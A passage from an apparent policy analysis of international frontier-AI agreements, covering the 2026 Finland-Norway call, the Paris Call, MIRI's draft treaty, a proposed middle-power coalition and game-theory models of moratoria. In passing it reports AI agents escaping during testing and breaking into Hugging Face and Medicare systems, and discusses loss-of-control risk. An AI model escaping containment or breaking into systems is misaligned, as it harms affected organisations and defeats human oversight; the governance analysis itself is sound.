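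## Agreements that need the consent of the United States and China

A limit on frontier AI can bind the leading developers only if the United States and China agree to enforce it. Other states can still draft terms, offer to check compliance and try to convince both governments that a deal would serve their interests. Finland and Norway made such an attempt on 21 September 2026 by launching "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

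### The September 2026 call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

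The original list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also lists South Korea as missing. Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI chip industry, as do the Netherlands and Germany, which signed.

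Governments that don't sign a declaration don't always oppose it. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some absent governments may have wanted to launch their own text. It reports that Britain preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. France held its own meeting seven weeks later.

The call has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency or compulsory testing regime and doesn't specify the thresholds. The call asks companies for "mandatory" tests, but a company can't make tests mandatory for its competitors, and its demand to governments mentions standards rather than laws. Testing before deployment would also come too late to prevent break-ins like those at Hugging Face and Medicare,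 which happened during OpenAI's own testing and internal use.

The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down. Infocom reports that the organisers deliberately left this out. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development earlier that month. The governments therefore asked for less than these chief executives did. A milder text is easier to sign, but the United States and China still did not sign it. Stubb hopes they will eventually join, according to Infocom.

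### Whether existing law could act sooner

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the call focuses on the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told cash.ch that governments are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on. He argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against computer attacks. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

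Spielkamp is right about the timing, because the European Commission can already fine developers, while the proposed institution has no draft charter yet. But existing law has gaps. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers agents that escape during testing, and the Medicare breach reportedly broke no current Australian law. If nobody at the company intended the attack, prosecutors would also struggle to jail an executive under a hacking law that requires intent.

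Enforcement also can't replace an agreement where the danger comes from competition between states. A European fine could make OpenAI contain its agents better, but it would give the US government no assurance about what Chinese developers were doing. Governments can pursue both, since the officials who investigate companies mostly don't negotiate treaties.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call, cites the September text and goes further in some respects. The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate", and build ways to shut models down. The shutdown promise, as published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*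 (2026), covers training and internal use, which the September text did not.

Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They recognised that it would be valuable to align how they classify incidents, but did not commit to doing so. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

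Sources differ on which governments signed. The Dutch page lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. All nine took part in the meeting, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the United States didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

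OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign the declaration, which shows that other governments can get commitments from American companies without waiting for the US government. But these commitments are weak. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and it sets no common limit on risk. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company might keep such a promise when doing so is easy, but a rival that hasn't signed gains an advantage whenever keeping it is burdensome.

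### What an international institution would have to do

Setting standards would be the easiest of the three tasks in the call. Experts would have to agree on which tests a developer should run, how much access and time outside testers need, and which results count as a failure. The last point is the most contentious, and most national rules on AI testing leave it out.

To verify compliance, the institution would need to confirm that a developer had tested its most capable model and not a weaker one, and to find large undeclared training runs. It would need access to data centres, records of how developers use their chips, and staff who can recognise false statements.

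The third task is to convene states when an AI model crosses a threshold, such as completing a simulated network attack in half of its attempts. But a model's test results depend on the tools and time testers give it, so a developer that wanted to avoid a meeting could provide too little of either. States would also have to meet quickly. Open-weight models may trail the frontier in cyber skills by as little as four months, so if governments took three months to meet and agree on a response, they might have only one month to carry it out before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

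Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also favours that model but has left the form open because some governments distrust the UN.

States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The comparison with AI works best for hardware, because inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, as well as large buildings and a great deal of electricity.

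Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from testing uranium, though. Uranium's enrichment level is strong evidence of its intended use, while the same chips can run a hospital's chatbot or train a prohibited model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which developers regard as a trade secret. A finished model is also much easier to hide than a bomb, because anyone who can copy the file can move it to another country.

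The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency with the same arrangement would fully inspect data centres in countries such as Norway and Finland, where the danger is smaller, but the United States and China would decide what it could see in theirs.

### A draft agreement led by the two leaders

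The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty intended to stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, while leaving existing AI services in use.

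The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

A limit on computation alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. If these improvements doubled what each operation achieves every year, a permitted training run in three years would match one that needs eight times the limit today. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is harder to verify than the computation limit, because researchers can work out ideas without a data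 centre. MIRI proposes using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services as well as inspections.

All other members would accept the same limits, declare their chips, admit inspectors and police their own researchers. This would end several national AI programmes. South Korea's A.X K1, for example, took about twice as many operations to train as the draft allows, although it was far from the frontier. Exempting such countries would be risky, because an American or Chinese developer could then move its work there. A non-leading state would give up the chance to catch up in return for an assurance that the leaders wouldn't pull further ahead.

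MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for the draft agreement. It thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if they adopted it now, but could become less effective as AI advances. The agreement also includes measures against countries that refuse to join.

### Whether self-interest could sustain a moratorium

A simple game shows when two rival governments would keep such an agreement without caring about anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each leading state can either pause or race towards superintelligence. If at least one races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000 units. If no catastrophe happens, the winner of the race gains 100 and the loser loses 50. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 25 on average. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. The expected payoffs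 are:

*race while the other pauses: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p*

*race while the other races: 25 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p*

*pause while the other races: −50 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p*

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 15 | −60 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | −26 | −98 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | −78 | −145 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | −180 | −240 | 0 |

At 1%, both governments prefer the race to a moratorium, so they have nothing to negotiate. At 5%, both would be better off if they paused, but each could gain 45 by cheating. An agreement would need a penalty large and likely enough to cancel that gain. Above about 9%, neither side gains by cheating as long as the other keeps the agreement.

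Trust still matters when the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since it loses 78 instead of 145. It should pause only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival is pausing. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, being one-third sure is enough, because winning the race is worth little compared with avoiding it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both governments believe the danger is equally large. In September Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade, The Straits Times reports. President Trump vowed the same month not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). If one government believes the risk is 10% and the other believes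 it is 1%, the second will race and the first has reason to follow. The game also leaves out domestic politics, corporate lobbying, and the possibility that racing alone is safer because the leader has more time.

### What other states could contribute

Other states can't change the leaders' payoffs much, but they could affect how dangerous each leader thinks the race is and how sure each is that the other has stopped.

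Washington may dismiss a Chinese warning about AI as an attempt to slow American companies, and Beijing may do the same with an American warning. Repeated test results from laboratories in Britain, Japan and Singapore would be harder to dismiss, as would incident reports from governments whose own systems an AI agent had entered, as happened to Australia. The common format and public repository promised in Paris would let experts in the United States and China compare such results.

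Other countries could supply inspectors and neutral testing sites for an agreement between the United States and China. Neither government is likely to let the other's officials examine its data centres, since they could steal designs or learn how to sabotage the machines. Engineers from Norway or Switzerland would be less threatening, though both governments would have to believe that the engineers weren't working for the other side. A third country could also host a facility where testers examine a model under rules both sides have approved. The facility would need strong protection from thieves and foreign intelligence services.

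These states can contribute most directly by controlling data centres on their own territory. About 18% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If a moratorium did not cover that compute, developers could move their work there. Governments could register large groups of chips, require operators to know who uses them, and admit inspectors before the United States and China do. That would test these methods on commercial data centres without exposing American or Chinese secrets.

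Middle powers could also pay for much of the inspectorate. It would need skilled staff, secure computers and years of research into verification, but this would cost far less than Leicht's $500 billion frontier project. A group of rich middle powers could begin the research now, so that the United States and China wouldn't have to wait for it if an accident suddenly made them willing to sign.

None of this obliges the United States or China to consent. A country may train inspectors who are never invited to inspect anything. The spending would still improve its ability to test models and supervise its own data centres, so it would lose less than if it had paid for a frontier model that failed.

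### Talks at the UN, between the leaders and at the G20

The UN has the widest membership. In summer 2026 all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a new scientific panel gave them its first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). France initiated a Security Council discussion of AI on 23 September. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that the Council begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify commitments, common tests for loss of control and a system for reporting serious incidents.

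A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be easy to support, since an international convention already prohibits biological weapons. But that convention has no inspectorate, and adding AI to the ban wouldn't create one. The United States and China can also each veto Security Council resolutions, so they could block any agency with the power to inspect them.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. Senior officials met on 20 September and discussed a channel for raising concerns about it. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is a small step, but it could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an escaped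 AI agent for a deliberate attack. Other countries are not part of these talks, which the United States and China could use to agree on safety or to keep the best models to themselves.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Libnanews reports that he has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Støre considers the G7 and G20 more focused forums than the UN, according to Infocom. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

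The G20 includes the United States and China as well as India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. It works by consensus, so either leading state could block an agreement, and it has no inspectors, so any agreement would depend on national governments to carry it out. Opening the American-Chinese incident channel to other members would be a more realistic goal for Britain than a limit on training. The United States and China have already accepted the principle of sharing incident reports, and countries like Australia would hear about a breach sooner.

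## A coalition that would act without the United States and China

The United States and China can each block an agreement at the UN or the G20, so the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI want other countries to form a coalition without those two and then press them to join. They set out this plan, which Leicht considers unsellable, in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*.

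### The premise and the plan

Like the Vassal's Wager, the plan is based on a forecast that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier work by the groups, predicts that such a race will end with one state dominating all others, people losing control of AI, or a state that is falling behind starting a war. A middle power could lose its independence or its population in any of these cases.

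This forecast is open to dispute. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and that a rival might keep up by stealing the leader's models. The groups also accept that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

Members of the coalition would limit their own AI under a verification system like the one in the MIRI draft. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. The groups cite the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. But Washington and Moscow supported both treaties, so neither shows that smaller states can use such rules against great powers.

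If an outsider continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise with each red line it crossed, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a similar clause in its own draft that acknowledges a right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

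All members would impose each penalty together. The United States and China would know in advance how much each step would harm them, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of on whichever country acted first. The groups hope that exclusion would become more harmful as the coalition grew, until each leading state saw that it could isolate the other by joining.

### Which countries could bring it into force

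The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. In 2025, world GDP was about $117 trillion and the world's population was about 8.2 billion, so the signatories would need a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and about 1.65 billion people. The table uses rounded 2025 figures.

| Group | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population | Meets |
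|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21.1 trillion | 18% | 450 million | 5% | Neither condition |
| EU, Canada, Australia | $25.2 trillion | 22% | 520 million | 6% | GDP only |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea | $35.6 trillion | 30% | 770 million | 9% | GDP only |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | $8.5 trillion | 7% | 2.46 billion | 30% | Population only |
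| EU, India | $25.2 trillion | 22% | 1.91 billion | 23% | Both |
| The seven rich members above, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | $40 trillion | 34% | 1.76 billion | 21% | Both |

Rich democracies easily have enough GDP but less than half the people they need. India could fill that gap alone. The EU and India together meet both conditions, though without Italy their combined GDP would fall just short. If India stayed out, all the rich members in the table together would need at least four other populous countries to join.

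India would therefore have great bargaining power over the terms, and would be the obvious country for Washington to approach with a better offer. It did not sign the September call, whose demands were far weaker. It has also refused for decades to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which it considers unfair because five states are allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. A treaty that bound the United States and China equally might avoid that complaint, but it would limit India's own AI.

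Meeting the threshold wouldn't guarantee much leverage over chips. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every state joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of the EU and India would have ASML and its German suppliers, but not TSMC, Korean memory or Japanese materials. Taiwan would be especially hard to include, because most other possible members don't recognise it as a state and China would object.

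The coalition would also be at an economic disadvantage at first. A coalition with 20% of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States (26%) and only a slightly larger one than China (17%). If it isolated both, its members would lose trade with 43% of the world economy, while the United States and China would lose trade with 20% and could still trade with each other.

A more hopeful commentary in Taipei Times (2026) argues that a united alliance of middle powers could rival the influence of the United States and China. But it describes the EU as an "incomplete" superpower because of its history and institutions. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so one government could veto a penalty the EU had promised.

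### Why members would be tempted to leave

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten equal countries are considering membership. Each member pays 10 units in lost trade. If at least eight take part, the pressure works and all ten countries gain 30 units from a safer world, including those that stayed out. With fewer than eight members, nobody gains anything. One country's payoff then depends on what the other nine do:

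| Other countries that are members | Payoff as a member | Payoff outside |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 20 | 30 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | −10 | 0 |

A country does better as a member only if exactly seven others belong. If more belong, it can leave and still get the benefit, and if fewer belong, it contributes without getting any benefit. The stable results are therefore a coalition of eight or no coalition.

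The entry condition solves part of this problem. Because the restrictions don't begin until enough countries have signed, an early signatory can't lose 10 units for nothing. But each country can still wait and hope that enough others will sign.

A leading state could also offer one member a private deal to leave, such as cheap chips or an exemption from tariffs. Forethought's proposal that allies support the United States in return for frontier AI shows what such a deal might look like. In a coalition of eight, the departing member would lose the 30 units of safety and save the 10 units of cost, so a deal worth 21 would be enough to tempt it. The coalition would then collapse, and the other seven members would lose 20 units each and the two outsiders 30 each, a total of 200. A threat of 21 units of new tariffs would work in the same way, because the member could avoid them by leaving.

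With all ten countries in the coalition, the leading state would have to persuade three to leave before the pressure failed. Each would be easier to persuade, though, because it would expect the coalition to survive without it. It could save 10, keep the 30 units of safety and take the deal as well. To hold a member in place, a penalty for leaving must satisfy one of these conditions:

*if the coalition would survive: penalty > 10 + value of the deal*

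*if the coalition would collapse: penalty > value of the deal − 20*

If the deal is worth 21, the penalty must exceed 31 in a coalition of ten but only 1 in a coalition of eight. A penalty of 32 would be enough in both cases, but it would be more than three times the cost of membership. If the leading state doubled its offer to 42, the penalty would have to exceed 52.

The penalty also has to be credible. If a country's departure broke up the coalition, there might be nobody left to punish it. In the coalition of ten, a member that saw a 50% chance of punishment would turn down a deal worth 21 only if the penalty were above 62. Members could instead pay a deposit when the agreement took effect and lose it if they left. Deposits would work better than the threat of trade sanctions, which would also hurt the countries imposing them, but governments would have to agree on who held the money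 and who decided whether a member had broken the rules.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that although members are supposed to absorb retaliation together, Washington can put pressure on them one at a time, which makes leaving early attractive. Amadori, who helped write the plan, called this a good point and said there hadn't been time to address it in the first version. He suggested "very heavy penalties" for leaving, but said that leaders must ultimately be deeply convinced of the danger.

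The game supports his view that belief is important. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units to a country instead of 30, and that its departure would cut the coalition's chance of success by 5 percentage points. By leaving, the country would lose 50 units in safety and save 10, so it would refuse any deal worth less than 40, even without a penalty. If success were worth only 30, it would lose 1.5 units in safety and still save 10, so it would leave without any offer.

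### What membership asks of a government

The export controls would be expensive for countries with a chip industry. ASML could lose €28 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if Taiwan and South Korea joined the coalition, because ASML could keep selling to them, but both countries would then have to stop supplying chips and memory to American companies. The coalition could compensate the countries hit hardest, which would require richer members such as Germany to pay for Korean or Taiwanese losses.

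The import restrictions would affect far more people. Companies, hospitals and universities in member countries would lose some or all of the American AI services they use. European leaders who protested the June 2026 cut-off would have to impose a much wider restriction on their own citizens, with no end date. Members couldn't fully replace these services by building better models of their own, because the agreement would limit that too. South Korea might have to abandon its model competition before any of the teams reached the frontier.

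Members would also strain the alliances that protect them. They could share the losses from economic retaliation equally, but that wouldn't help much if the United States withdrew its troops from South Korea, because payments from Canada couldn't replace them.

Governments would have to accept joint decisions as well. A country would have to impose the agreed embargo even if its parliament thought the breach was too minor to justify it. The evidence might be hard to judge, especially if it came from another member's spies. Many of these states rely on the United States for intelligence, so they might know least about the American projects they most needed to monitor.

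Leicht objects that the plan gives countries no "off-ramps", or ways to back out, and rewards them greatly for defecting. The groups want penalties to follow automatically because a threat is more convincing if the government making it can't easily change its mind. Automatic penalties also make the agreement harder to sign, since a new government would inherit commitments that could damage its economy. Leicht also thinks Americans would rightly take offence at an attempt to regulate their economy without asking their voters.

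Amadori proposes awareness campaigns to overcome public indifference. He says most people don't know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and wouldn't like it if they did. Polls give him some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But people can agree with a statement in a poll without giving anything up, and governments would be asking them to give up useful services and perhaps their jobs.

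### Whether the leading states would stop

Even a united coalition might fail to change American or Chinese policy. Nagy and Ping (2025), in *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers*, argue that unequal power, economic dependence and defection undermine middle power coalitions. They cite middle powers' failure to coordinate their response to American tariff threats. Superintelligence is much more dangerous than tariffs, so coalition members have a stronger reason to cooperate, but a leading state that expects to win also has a stronger reason to resist them.

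Roussel and colleagues model a race between two states and assume a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races. They find that a pause is more attractive when the winner gains a smaller advantage over the loser. A credible threat to isolate any state that built superintelligence could reduce that advantage, as long as the winner still needed foreign trade.

In the same model, however, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. An embargo on chips and chipmaking machines would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, which already lack the best machines. Unless the embargo stopped both countries, it could narrow the American lead and intensify the race. Washington might also suspect the coalition of helping China. If China joined the coalition to isolate the United States, several American allies would probably leave it.

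The claim of self-defence is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but few would probably extend it to a training run that might fail. An agreement between members also can't take away the legal rights of countries that never signed it.

Attacking a data centre in the United States or China could start a war with a nuclear power. Britain, France and India also have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over a training run would hardly be believable. Delaney examines whether China could use sabotage or military threats to force the United States to slow down, and estimates about a 25% chance of delaying it by at least six months. He multiplies three rough estimates: a 70% chance that China expects superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance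 that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

The coalition's chances are probably lower than China's, because many of its members depend on the United States and would have to agree on each attack. Its one advantage is that it would limit its own AI, and Delaney expects Washington to be more willing to negotiate with a challenger that isn't trying to overtake it.

He also explains why red lines are hard to enforce. A developer can increase its computing power gradually, so that no single step seems serious enough to justify an attack. The coalition could set an exact limit in advance, but it would still need inspectors or spies to find out when a developer crossed it.

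### The belief the plan needs, and when

The plan depends on leaders believing that a race would end in catastrophe or domination. A government that expects AI to remain a normal technology has no reason to accept these losses. One that fears loss of control but doubts the coalition can prevent it also has little reason to join. That second government would do better to share test results, build defences and support an agreement with the leading states.

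MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that countries make enormous sacrifices when they face a common threat. In the Second World War, Britain allied itself with the Soviet Union, and American war spending peaked at more than 40% of GDP. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear threat than a hostile army. The Soviet Union also joined Britain only after Germany invaded Soviet territory, whereas members of this coalition would have to act before a disaster, and against the United States, which protects many of them.

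The LessWrong commenter also objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori agrees, and says this is why the plan includes the right of self-defence. He thinks economic pressure could at least slow the leaders down while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. When time is short, the plan therefore depends most on that deterrent, which is its least credible part.

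The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993 and came into force in 1997, more than four years later. Suppose the coalition's agreement also took four years to come into force, and a complete chip embargo then took another year to halve a developer's planned computing power. The coalition would be too late if superintelligence were three years away. If it were ten years away, the members could apply strong pressure for several years, though the leading states would use the time to build their own supply chains. An agreement prepared in advance could take effect sooner after an accident, but only if enough governments were ready to sign.

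Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for Persuasion, Miotti (2026) warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make development impossible to monitor within a few years. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty. A ban that started in the United States would spare its allies most of the retaliation and private deals that threaten a coalition of middle powers.

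The coalition's best chance would come if an alarming but limited accident changed leaders' minds while superintelligence was still many years away. Countries that signed early would then give up fairly little, since the restrictions would start only after enough countries had joined. Before that point, however, Washington could still punish the first signatories, and the agreement would not protect them.

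## How powerful states have responded to pressure from smaller ones

The coalition plan assumes that the United States and China would give in if enough smaller states penalized them for refusing. Leicht expects them to retaliate instead. No group of governments has yet tried to force either country to slow its AI development, so the best evidence comes from disputes over issues such as chips, online platforms, nuclear weapons and landmines.

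### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry, fearing that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China, barred the company for a year from making major changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

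Nexperia's Chinese factories cut up and package wafers made in Europe, so the Dutch side could withhold the wafers and China could withhold the finished chips. China soon restricted exports of the chips, and carmakers ran short. After talks that November, the Netherlands suspended its order and China eased the restrictions.

Neither side got what it wanted. The Dutch ministry could withdraw its own order but not the court's, so Wingtech still lacked voting control almost a year later, as Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reports. The Dutch side lost control of the Chinese factories, which stopped taking instructions from headquarters in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026.

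The wafer cut-off also quickly lost its effect. Zhang (2026) reports in the state-run China Daily, in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, that the Chinese business reached mass production without the Dutch supply in less than 11 months. The legal fight continues. In November 2026 the Dutch court told Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech replied that the order had no effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

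China has treated other countries similarly. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how China imposed export controls on Japan after the Japanese prime minister spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan. China also restricted exports to some European companies one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms, though China gave arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. Through these controls, Beijing has learned in detail which foreign companies depend on its products, which will help it choose targets next time. SIPRI concludes that middle powers "can do little to influence the actions of China or the USA directly".

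The Nexperia case is a warning to any government that considers its own chokepoint in frontier AI but not the other side's. Nexperia's chips are far less advanced than Nvidia's, but factories stopped without them. The case is weaker evidence of how much a leading state would endure over frontier AI, because nobody expected Nexperia to decide which country would dominate the world.

### The United States and the EU's digital rules

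The EU's dispute with Washington over online platforms is a closer comparison, since the Commission enforces both the platform laws and the AI Act, and Google is subject to both. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and open some of their data to researchers. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest technology companies from favouring their own services. The EU can fine companies that break these laws, and it controls access to a market they don't want to lose.

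On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act (karat, *The Transatlantic Censorship War*). Less than three weeks later the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country: Thierry Breton, formerly the EU's top technology regulator, and four campaigners against disinformation (Bahgat 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). A visa ban does the United States almost no harm, but it may make other officials think about what could happen to them after they leave office.

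In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation, said the penalties against American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a "substantial" tariff, according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026).

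The tariff threat was much larger than Google's fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so if trade stayed the same, each extra percentage point of tariff would raise about €5.3 billion a year, or six times the fine. American importers would bear part of that cost, which is one reason a president might hesitate.

Four months later Trump had apparently still not formally opened the investigation. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion article of 28 November, was still urging him to do so. The EU has kept both laws and still uses them. On 2 December it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

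The EU did make concessions on trade. Under a deal reached in Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025, it agreed to let in American industrial goods duty-free, and it passed the necessary law in June 2026. In return, the United States limited its tariffs on most European goods to 15%. The EU also promised not to let European telecoms companies charge American platforms for using their networks, though members of the European Parliament are now reconsidering such fees.

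It is harder to tell whether the EU softened its enforcement. The Financial Times reported that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months, and quoted an official who said the Commission avoids needless provocation over technology. The EU's top competition official denied that political pressure stops the Commission from opening cases. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarises both views, which are compatible because the Commission could open a case and then work slowly or choose a small fine. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Google's parent company had a turnover of more than $400 billion in 2025, so the July fine was about a fortieth of the maximum, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

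American institutions gave the Europeans some help. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, and later ones face lawsuits. iPress' *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, says that these rulings and the approaching midterm elections encouraged the EU to play for time. American researchers also challenged an immigration policy aimed at foreigners who study or moderate online content. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) reports that a federal judge suspended the policy in July 2026, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech.

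The EU's rules also have opponents in Washington. In October, the lobby group Public Policy Solutions began a six-figure advertising campaign supporting the trade investigation. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026) reports that the group also wants federal agencies to review their contracts with European companies.

American pressure may work better against new European rules than against existing ones. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived the idea of an EU-wide digital tax, and the State Department objected. Every member state would have to agree to the tax, so Washington needs only one to refuse. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta as reluctant. To stop a fine under a law already in force, Washington has to persuade the Commission, so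 the EU may find existing rules easier to defend.

The AI Act is already law, so on this point the comparison favours the EU. A rule that made developers contain their agents would also protect Americans, whereas the Google fine mainly helps Google's rivals and customers. But the US government cares more about its lead in AI than about how Google runs its app store, and would probably defend that lead harder.

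### Ireland and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

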